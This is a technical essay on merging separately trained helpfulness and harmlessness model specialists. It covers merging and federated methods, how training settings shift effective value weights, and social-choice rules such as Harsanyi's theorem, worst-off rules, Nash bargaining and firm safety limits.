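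TSVM keeps the strongest rules from each specialist. It then adjusts their input directions as little as possible to make them perpendicular to one another, does the same for the output directions, and adds the rules together. This works well if the specialists learned unrelated things and their directions overlap by accident. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that two task vectors can be nearly perpendicular overall while their strongest directions overlap substantially. This may be why the overall angle predicts so little. But *AdaRank* (2025) points out that methods like TSVM decompose each task separately, so some correlation between tasks remains.

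But when two specialists really disagree about the same request, TSVM can make the merged layer do something that neither learned. Suppose each specialist has one rule of strength 1. The rules' input directions are 10° apart, because both respond to questions about theft, and their output directions are 170° apart, because one pushes towards answering and the other towards refusing. For an input midway between the two input directions, adding the rules directly nearly cancels them and leaves a change of length 0.17. TSVM makes both angles 90°, which increases the length to 1.0, along an output direction that was only a minor part of either specialist's rule. Such direct opposition may be rare, since a real layer has many more rules and TSVM did well in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

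Yang and colleagues' RESM adds two adjustments to TSVM. One multiplies each specialist's rule strengths in a layer by that specialist's share of the layer's unusually large changes, meaning changes more than three standard deviations above the average size for their row. If the helpfulness specialist's large changes add up to 3 and the harmlessness specialist's to 1, their multipliers are 0.75 and 0.25. The appendix describes the opposite effect, in which specialists with fewer large changes get more weight. In either case, the balance between the values varies from layer to layer for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences.

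RESM also sets how many rules to keep in each layer, as a fraction $0.2+0.6\,\Omega$ of the maximum, where $\Omega$ is the share of weights that changed by less than 0.1. If preference training changes weights as little as Yu and colleagues found for supervised fine-tuning, and the code doesn't rescale the changes first, then $\Omega$ is 1 everywhere and RESM keeps 80% of the rules in every layer instead of adapting the number to each one.

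The theory behind RESM treats the specialists' directions as random and defines a conflict as a cosine above 0.3, so two exactly opposite directions don't count as a conflict.

### Federated algorithms adapted to a single merge

Tao and colleagues looked for federated algorithms that work in one round, with no further training or data. This requirement excludes SCAFFOLD, because finished specialists have no local steps left to correct. FedProx would have to keep every specialist close to the starting model, which could stop the specialists from learning their tasks. Tao and colleagues also exclude FedExP for needing several rounds, although its formula for the outer step size uses only the current task vectors.

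They adapted four algorithms:

- FedNova divides each task vector by the specialist's total step size over training, then rescales all of them by the average total.
- FedGMA shrinks changes to weights on which the specialists' signs disagree too much.
- Median takes the middle value of the changes to each weight.
- CCLIP shortens any task vector that is longer than a chosen limit.

FedNova corrects for differences in the number of training steps. If the harmlessness specialist takes three times as many steps and neither specialist is near its optimum, a plain average roughly triples the weight on harmlessness, and FedNova undoes this. If both have converged, the extra steps made no difference, and FedNova creates an imbalance in favour of helpfulness. Taking the median changes nothing with two specialists, because the median of two numbers is their average. FedNova and CCLIP each multiply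 a whole task vector by one number, so they can't weight the specialists differently in different directions.

Tao and colleagues tested the algorithms on eight image classifiers trained from CLIP, merging all 247 possible groups of two or more. They used two sets of classifiers, one with the learning rate and training length that suited each task and one with the same settings for every task. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the specialists' own accuracy.

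| Method | Accuracy with all eight merged, unequal training | Groups improved, unequal training | Groups improved, equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 67.3% | – | – |
| FedNova | 69.6% | 64% | Not applicable |
| FedGMA | 68.6% | 40% | 10% |
| Median | 74.6% | 68% | 6% |
| CCLIP | 74.8% | 92% | 49% |

Task arithmetic with equally trained classifiers scored 77.3%, better than any of the repairs. One classifier, which reads house numbers, had been trained at ten times the usual learning rate, and its task vector was about eight times as long as the next longest. Median and CCLIP helped mainly by limiting that vector's influence, and accuracy on house numbers fell from 79% to below 60%. If the long task vector had belonged to a harmlessness specialist, the same methods would have raised the average but made the merged model less safe.

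Tao and colleagues conclude that unequal training is a bigger problem in practice than differences between tasks. Their conclusion is convincing for image classifiers, whose tasks hardly conflict, but it may not hold for specialists trained to favor different replies to the same prompt.

The results were less consistent for three Llama 2 models with 13 billion parameters, which specialised in following instructions, mathematics and code. When all three were merged, task arithmetic did best on instructions and code, but CCLIP beat it on mathematics. Median did even better on mathematics, scoring 65.7% on one test compared with 58.5% for task arithmetic, but it cut the score on a coding test from 25.2% to 10.4%. The mathematics task vector had the middle length (53, compared with 143 for instructions and 5 for code), so the median often took the mathematics specialist's value.

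### Do opposite signs mean opposite values?

TIES and FedGMA both treat changes with opposite signs as conflicting. Tao and colleagues' experiments with pairs of Llama 2 models test this fairly directly, because with two models their version of FedGMA deletes every change whose sign differs between them. AlpacaEval measures instruction following, GSM8K measures mathematics, and HumanEval measures coding.

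| Models merged | Test | Task arithmetic | Opposite signs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and code | AlpacaEval | 79.8 | 49.6 |
| Instructions and code | HumanEval | 32.3 | 20.1 |
| Instructions and mathematics | AlpacaEval | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| Instructions and mathematics | GSM8K | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Mathematics and code | GSM8K | 64.2 | 65.5 |
| Mathematics and code | HumanEval | 1.2 | 15.9 |

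Deleting changes with opposite signs badly damaged the merge of the instruction and code models. The instruction task vector was 28 times as long as the code one, so a tiny change in the code model could cause the deletion of a large and useful change in the instruction model. Deletion did help coding in the merge with the mathematics model, perhaps because it removed part of a task vector that had outweighed the code model's. If opposite signs marked harmful conflict, deletion should have helped fairly consistently. Relative length seems to explain these results better than sign does.

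Opposite signs can also arise without any difference in goals, as Yadav and colleagues found in models trained for the same task. Some occur by chance. If two specialists each keep a random 20% of their changes, the kept changes will overlap on about 4% of the weights and have opposite signs on about half of those.

The earlier toy logit, $uv$, shows why signs are such poor evidence. The starting model is again at $(1,1)$. Specialists at $(2,0.75)$ and $(0.75,2)$ both have a logit of 1.5, so they behave identically, even though each weight rose in one specialist and fell in the other. TIES would merge them into $(2,2)$, which has a logit of 4.

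Now let the logit be $u-v$, with the same starting model. Specialists at $(2,1.5)$ and $(1.5,2)$ each increased both weights, but the first has a logit of 0.5 and the second −0.5. If a positive logit means answering and a negative one means refusing, the first answers and the second refuses, even though the signs of their weight changes all match. A weight's effect depends on the other weights and on the prompt, so comparing replies to the same prompts is a much better way to find conflicts between values than comparing signs.

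### Which methods aim at the joint optimum

The table shows the results of applying these methods to the two-weight example, starting from $(0.2,0.7)$ with equal weight on both values. The starting model's losses are 0.73 on helpfulness and 0.43 on harmlessness. TSVM and RESM are missing because they need whole matrices.

| Method | Needs besides the weights | Merged model | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
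| Fisher merging | Gradients on training examples | (0.10, 0.90) with the true curvatures | Joint optimum |
| RegMean | Inputs to each layer | (0.10, 0.90) | Joint optimum for matching the specialists' outputs |
| TIES | Nothing | (1.00, 0.00) | Less interference and dilution |
| DARE, then averaging | Nothing | (0.50, 0.50) on average | Less interference |
| FedGMA | Nothing | (0.20, 0.70) | Less interference |
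| Median | Nothing | (0.50, 0.50) | Less influence for extreme changes |
| CCLIP, cutting to the shorter length | Nothing | (0.44, 0.48) | Less influence for long task vectors |
| FedNova, after equal training | Step sizes and number of steps | (0.50, 0.50) | Equal influence despite unequal training |

FedGMA does well here only because the starting model was good and it deleted everything the specialists had learned.

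Merging methods that aim at the joint optimum, such as Fisher merging and RegMean, don't always beat other methods. When Yadav and colleagues merged T5-Large specialists in several language tasks, plain averaging scored 59.6, Fisher merging 64.6, RegMean 73.2 and TIES 76.9, while joint training scored 88.1. TIES may have beaten Fisher merging and RegMean because their curvature estimates were poor, and because tasks that conflict little give TIES few chances to discard the wrong change. The order could reverse for value specialists, but Yang and colleagues included neither Fisher merging nor RegMean among the twelve existing methods they tested on helpful, honest and harmless models.

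## Whose compromise an average implements

Fisher merging and RegMean aim at the joint optimum for whatever weights a developer has assigned to the values. A plain average also has coefficients, but they can differ a lot from the values' effective weights in the merged model. A developer who averages two specialists equally may in effect weight harmlessness three times as heavily as helpfulness, because of training settings that nobody thought of as moral choices.

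### Training length changes the weights

*Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, which introduced FedNova, studies clients that take different numbers of local steps per round. Let $w_i$ be specialist $i$'s averaging coefficient and $K_i$ its number of steps. If the steps are small, repeated averaging settles near the optimum for the weights

$$\tilde w_i=\frac{w_iK_i}{\sum_j w_jK_j}.$$

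Suppose a model has one weight, with the helpfulness optimum at 1, the harmlessness optimum at 0 and a curvature of 1 for both. The equal-weight joint optimum is 0.5. If the helpfulness specialist takes 10 steps per round and the harmlessness specialist takes 30, the formula gives 0.25, but with a step size of 0.01 the merged model settles at 0.27.

The imbalance fades as the specialists approach their own optima. With a step size of 0.1, the merged model settles at 0.40, and with full training it settles at 0.5. FedNova's correction works well for small steps (0.52) but is too strong for larger ones (0.67).

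Client drift caused by differences in curvature goes away as the local steps shrink. This error doesn't. The paper's bound for general smooth losses includes a term proportional to $\chi^2\kappa^2$, where $\kappa^2$ measures how much the clients' gradients differ and

$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(w_i-\tilde w_i)^2}{\tilde w_i}.$$

In the example, $\chi^2$ is one-third regardless of the step size. The paper also constructs a problem on which the error is this large, so a better proof couldn't remove the term.

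Dataset size can count twice, through the number of training steps and through the averaging coefficients. If each specialist makes the same number of passes over its own data, its number of steps is proportional to its number of examples. With three times as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness ones, equal coefficients give helpfulness an effective weight of 0.75. The original federated averaging rule also sets the coefficients in proportion to dataset size, which raises the weight to 0.9.

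The optimiser also affects how much influence each specialist has. Momentum takes several steps to build up, so it increases the influence of longer runs. With a momentum factor of 0.9, a specialist that takes 30 steps has about five times the influence of one that takes 10, instead of three times. A FedProx penalty has the opposite effect, because it limits how much the later steps can add.

The paper tested FedNova on a standard set of small photographs, split among 16 clients with uneven mixtures of classes. The clients took between 16 and 408 training steps per round. After 100 rounds, FedNova reached 66.3% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for federated averaging. With momentum, FedNova reached 73.3% and federated averaging 65.3%. These gains came from restoring client weights that everyone already accepted. For value specialists, the same correction helps only if the developer has good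 reasons for the weights it restores.

### Reward scale and penalty strength

Doubling a specialist's reward doubles that reward's effective weight in pooling, just as halving the specialist's KL penalty does. In general, multiplying reward $i$ by $s_i$ makes its effective weight proportional to $w_is_i/\beta_i$.

Nobody deliberately chooses the scale of a learned reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reply that raters prefer 73% of the time gets a reward 1 higher than the alternative, and one preferred 95% of the time gets a reward 2.9 higher. Suppose raters for helpfulness prefer a full answer to the shop owner 73% of the time, while raters for harmlessness prefer a refusal 95% of the time. Pooling the two rewards equally then favours refusal, and helpfulness would need a weight of about 0.75 to balance harmlessness. Yet the harmlessness raters' near-unanimous preference may, as noted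 earlier, be mild.

Without a reference penalty, multiplying a reward by ten doesn't move the specialist's optimum, so the weight average of two fully trained specialists doesn't depend on reward scale, even when a developer set that scale on purpose. With a penalty, scaling up the reward moves the specialist further from the reference model and makes its task vector longer.

The table starts from equal coefficients and changes only how the harmlessness specialist trains. The first three rows assume small local steps, and the last two assume exact pooling.

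| Harmlessness specialist | Effective weight on harmlessness |
|---|---|
| Same training as the helpfulness specialist | 0.50 |
| 30 local steps against 10 | 0.75 |
| 30 local steps against 10, both with momentum | 0.84 |
| Reward multiplied by two | 0.67 |
| KL penalty halved | 0.67 |

### Harsanyi's case for a weighted sum

Correcting these settings gives a developer control over the weights, but it doesn't show that a weighted sum is the right target. The best-known argument that it is comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved his aggregation theorem in 1955. It concerns a group that has to rank lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes are uncertain, and it has three premises:

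1. Each member ranks lotteries by expected utility, as a member does whose preferences satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.
2. The group's own ranking satisfies the same axioms.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. To see why, represent each lottery by a point whose coordinates are the members' expected utilities. By the third premise, lotteries at the same point have the same group utility, so group utility depends only on the coordinates. Mixing two lotteries mixes their points and their group utilities in the same proportions, so group utility must be a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. If the group must also prefer any option that is better for one member and worse for none, every weight is positive.

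The theorem also applies when values take the place of members. A language model is a lottery over replies, and RLHF already scores it by expected reward. So if a developer's overall ranking of models satisfies the axioms and depends only on expected helpfulness and expected harmlessness, the developer must be maximising a weighted sum of the two, with the same weights for requests about weapons, medicines and shoplifting. This supports requiring a coherent compromise to trade the two values at a constant rate. The KL penalty doesn't fit the theorem because it isn't linear in the probabilities, but it is meant to guard against errors in the rewards, not to express another value.

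The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be or put the members' utilities on a common scale, because multiplying a member's utilities by any positive number doesn't change the preferences they represent. If someone multiplies the harmlessness utility by ten, the weight on that utility must fall to a tenth to keep the group's ranking the same. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides how much harmlessness is worth one unit of helpfulness.

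### Objections to the theorem

Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that these utilities describe how people choose between risks and do not necessarily measure how well off people are. Their sum may therefore have little to do with welfare. The objection applies at least as strongly to learned rewards, because their scale depends on how often raters agree.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the theorem leaves out fair chances. If two people have equal claims to something that can't be shared, tossing a coin seems fairer than naming one of them, but a weighted sum can give both procedures the same score. Similarly, one model might always answer shop owners and always refuse pharmacists, while another answers each group half the time. If the groups' questions are equally useful and equally risky, both models have the same expected helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer may still care which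 groups are refused, and would then have to reject the third premise or add fairness as another value.

Disagreements about facts create a further problem. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that if members differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, a group generally can't satisfy the axioms and respect unanimous preferences unless one member's preferences decide everything. Value specialists can differ in this way. Helpfulness raters might assume that one in a thousand people who ask about shoplifting is a thief, while harmlessness raters, who have spent their time provoking models, might assume that half are.

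Evidence about who sends such questions should settle this part of the disagreement, and averaging the two views is a poor substitute. A developer can't fix the problem by lowering the overall weight on harmlessness either, because the harmlessness raters might be far too suspicious about shoplifting and about right on weapons, and no single weight would suit both. Of the three objections, this one seems the most relevant to merging, because separate datasets make it easy for each specialist to learn from a different picture of the user.

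### Rules for the worst-off

A weighted sum allows a large gain for one member to outweigh a serious loss for another. Agnostic federated learning, which Mehryar Mohri, Gary Sivek and Ananda Theertha Suresh proposed in 2019, protects against this by solving

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\;\sum_i\lambda_iL_i(\theta),$$

where $\Lambda$ is a set of possible mixtures of clients. If $\Lambda$ contains every mixture, the method minimises the largest client loss. For convex losses, the solution is also a joint optimum for some weights, so it can still have a constant exchange rate. The rule just gives a different way of choosing the weights.

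The rule still needs a common scale, because someone has to compare the losses to know which is largest. In the two-weight example, it chooses $(0.1,0.9)$, where both losses are 0.45. If the developer doubles every harmlessness loss, the rule chooses $(0.05,0.79)$, which amounts to reducing the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.3.

MaxMin-RLHF (2024) applies the idea to language models. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) describes the method as learning a reward model for each group of people and updating the language model for whichever group is doing worst.

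The result depends heavily on whether the rule compares average scores or scores for individual replies. In one version of the earlier shop owner example, the partial answer scores 0.8 on each value, while the full answer and the refusal each score 2 on one value and 0 on the other. The weighted sum gives the partial answer 18% of the time. Rewarding each reply by its lower score raises this to 92%, because the full answer and the refusal then each get 0. This rule also gives no credit for improving a reply's higher score. If every soup recipe scores 1 for harmlessness, raising a recipe's helpfulness from 1 to 2 does not increase its reward.

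The moral case for helping the worst-off people also applies poorly to values. John Rawls and others objected to summing welfare across people because one person's gain doesn't compensate someone else for a loss. But nobody is necessarily wronged when helpfulness has the lower score, because helpfulness isn't a person. The people affected are users and third parties, each of whom may care about both values. Worst-off rules therefore make more sense when each client represents a country or a patient group than when each represents a value.

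### Bargaining between the values

A bargaining solution starts from what each side would have without an agreement. John Nash's solution, from 1950, maximises the product of the sides' gains over that fallback. For two losses with fallback levels $d_{\text{help}}$ and $d_{\text{harm}}$, it maximises

$$(d_{\text{help}}-L_{\text{help}})(d_{\text{harm}}-L_{\text{harm}}).$$

Doubling one loss and its fallback level doubles the product for every model, so the rule still picks the same model. This is the only rule here that doesn't need a common scale, but it does need a fallback, and the choice of fallback can matter as much as the choice of scale. The table applies each rule to the two-weight example. The weights refer to the original losses, and the starting model is at $(0.2,0.7)$, as in the previous section.

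| Rule | Implied weight on helpfulness | After doubling the harmlessness loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Smallest worst loss | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Nash, falling back to the plain average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nash, falling back to the starting model | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The starting model is already fairly harmless, with losses of 0.43 on harmlessness and 0.73 on helpfulness. There is therefore little room to improve harmlessness, and the bargain has to favour it to improve it at all. Favouring it would make sense if the bargain were between two hospitals that could each reject the agreement and keep their own model. It is harder to justify for values, because the starting model's harmlessness may only reflect an earlier team's choice of training data.

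All these rules choose undominated models, so none of them would choose the plain average at $(0.5,0.5)$. The weighted sum has the best support for a developer combining values, provided the developer sets the weights openly and on a stated scale. FIRM, for example, lets developers state their preferences between rewards directly. Bargaining suits separate organisations that must agree on one model.

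### Tests of aggregation rules on survey answers

Two papers compare some of these rules in federated RLHF. Both combine rewards to train a single model rather than averaging separately trained weights, so they test the choice of target without any client drift.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki use 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, on topics such as politics and religion, and treat each country as a client. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model either assigns probabilities to the possible answers or ranks them. For each country, a small predictor estimates how people there would answer, and the country's reward measures how well the model's output matches. The server averages the countries' rewards, takes their minimum or maximum, or combines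 them with an adaptive rule, and then trains the model with PPO.

The adaptive rule gives more weight to countries that the model has served badly so far. If $h_g$ is country $g$'s past score, its weight is

$$\alpha_g=\frac{\exp\big((1-h_g)/0.1\big)}{\sum_{g'}\exp\big((1-h_{g'})/0.1\big)}.$$

With two countries whose past scores are 0.8 and 0.7, the weights $\alpha_g$ are 0.27 and 0.73. The rule combines the rewards $r_g$ of $N$ countries as $\log\big(\tfrac1N\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\big)$, and goes back to a plain average once the rewards are nearly equal. With many countries, each $\alpha_g r_g$ is small, so the formula approximates a weighted sum whose weights change during training. The exponential also gives slightly more weight to whichever country is better served on the current question, which works against the rule's purpose.

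APPA, the 2026 method, refines the adaptive rule by smoothing the past scores and raising the threshold for returning to a plain average. Srewa and colleagues tested it on three small models and added a survey of demographic groups in the United States. The table shows Gemma's results on ranking answers to the global survey. Higher scores are better, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Rule for combining rewards | 2025 study: average | 2025 study: worst-served country | 2026 study: average | 2026 study: worst-served country |
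|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.469 | 0.359 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.475 | 0.420 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.511 | 0.461 |

In the 2025 study, the adaptive rule had the best average score, but plain averaging did better for the worst-served country. The paper's text incorrectly says that the adaptive rule had the best worst-country score in this test. The minimum rule scored lowest on that measure, even though it is meant to help the worst-served country. The rules hardly differed on the task of assigning probabilities. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may be relatively easy to align across groups.

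The 2026 results are more favourable. *APPA* reports an improvement of up to 28% for the worst-served group, which matches the rise from 0.359 to 0.461 in the table. Before any training, Gemma scored 0.461 on average and 0.434 for its worst-served country. Training on the average reward therefore raised the average by only 0.008 and lowered the worst-served country's score by 0.075, a loss that the average does not show.

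The advantage is not consistent, though. On the US survey's ranking task, the minimum rule did slightly better than APPA for the worst-served group with both Llama (0.294 against 0.285) and Qwen (0.237 against 0.230). When Qwen had to assign probabilities instead, the minimum rule also had the better average, 0.82 against 0.78.

The two studies also report different results for plain averaging. With the same base model, survey and type of reward, it scored 0.47 for the worst-served country in one study and 0.359 in the other, though the setups differ in details such as learning rates and the number of answer options. The gap between the two scores is about as large as the biggest difference between rules in either study, and the tables have no margins of error, so the ranking of the rules is far from settled.

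### Why an exchange rate can't express a firm limit

Some commitments aren't meant to be traded off against other values at any exchange rate. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced in October 2026 that the company had reorganised its public description of model behaviour around five values, including harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means both respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A developer can use an exchange rate to weigh foreseeable consequences, but not to express a firm boundary.

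Suppose a developer counts one set of working weapon instructions as a loss of 1,000 units and a slightly better reply to an ordinary request as a gain of 0.01. A change in training that improves a million ordinary replies and lets through one more set of instructions has a net gain of 9,000. Raising the loss to 100 million units prevents that trade, but then answering a chemistry question with a one-in-ten-million chance of contributing to a weapon has an expected loss of 10 units. If a good answer is worth 1 unit, the model should refuse. Enough small benefits can outweigh a violation however large a loss the developer assigns to it, and larger losses make the model refuse over increasingly remote risks.

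Firm limits also conflict with one of Harsanyi's premises, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of continuity. It requires that, for any three options ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Let the best be a useful answer, the middle a refusal and the worst a set of weapon instructions. Someone with a firm limit would reject every gamble with any chance of producing the instructions, so no gamble is exactly as good as the refusal. Harsanyi's theorem therefore can't show that such a person should use a weighted sum.

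A strict priority is harder still to represent. Suppose a developer always prefers the more harmless model and considers helpfulness only to break exact ties. Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that when both scores can vary continuously, no single numerical score reproduces such a ranking. Each level of harmlessness would need its own interval of scores to reflect differences in helpfulness, and the number line can't fit that many separate intervals. If there were only a few possible scores, a large enough weight on harmlessness would work. But a language model's expected scores depend on probabilities, which can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so no fixed weight is large enough.

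In the Model Spec's chain of command, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that this chain of command and the Spec's red-line principles are essentially unchanged from the previous version. But one principle, on controlling side effects, moved from the root level, which is reserved for the Spec itself, to a level that users can explicitly override. The move changed who may set the principle aside, which a coefficient in a weighted average cannot specify.

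Averaging can also weaken a limit that one specialist has learned well. Suppose a harmlessness specialist answers one weapons request in 10,000, a helpfulness specialist answers 99% of them, and both refuse the rest. Pooling the two equally gives a model that answers about 9%. Giving the harmlessness specialist a coefficient of 0.9 reduces this to about one in 2,500, which is still four times its own rate. Only a probability of exactly zero would rule out an answer at any positive coefficient, and a softmax never produces a zero.

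### Enforcing limits outside the average

The average doesn't have to enforce the limits, because a developer can first rule out forbidden replies and then use a weighted sum to choose among the rest. This is coherent, and Harsanyi's argument can still apply to the choice among permitted replies. It also resembles how companies deploy models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside the alignment of the model itself.

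This argument is largely right, but filters make mistakes too. A filter blocks any reply that scores above a threshold of suspicion, and a stricter threshold blocks more harmless replies. Choosing the threshold therefore means choosing an exchange rate again, although a developer can set it separately for each kind of forbidden content. The filter's protection also depends on the model behind it. If the filter misses 1% of forbidden replies, weapon instructions from the harmlessness specialist in the last example get through about once in a million requests, while those from the equally pooled model get through about 900 times as often.

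Filters help less with the chain of command, because whether a reply is acceptable can depend on who gave which instruction. They also protect only people who leave them on. Most of the merging experiments covered earlier used models whose weights anyone can download and run privately without a filter.

A developer can also apply a limit when choosing the merge, by rejecting every mixture that breaks it in testing. This is better than relying on an average harm score or on Safe RLHF's limit on average cost, since a model can do well on either while still producing a few very harmful replies. But testing can only give an upper bound on how often violations occur. If a merged model refuses 3,000 randomly chosen weapons requests in a row, the developer can be about 95% confident that it answers fewer than one in 1,000 requests of that kind. Determined users will look for requests the test didn't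 include.
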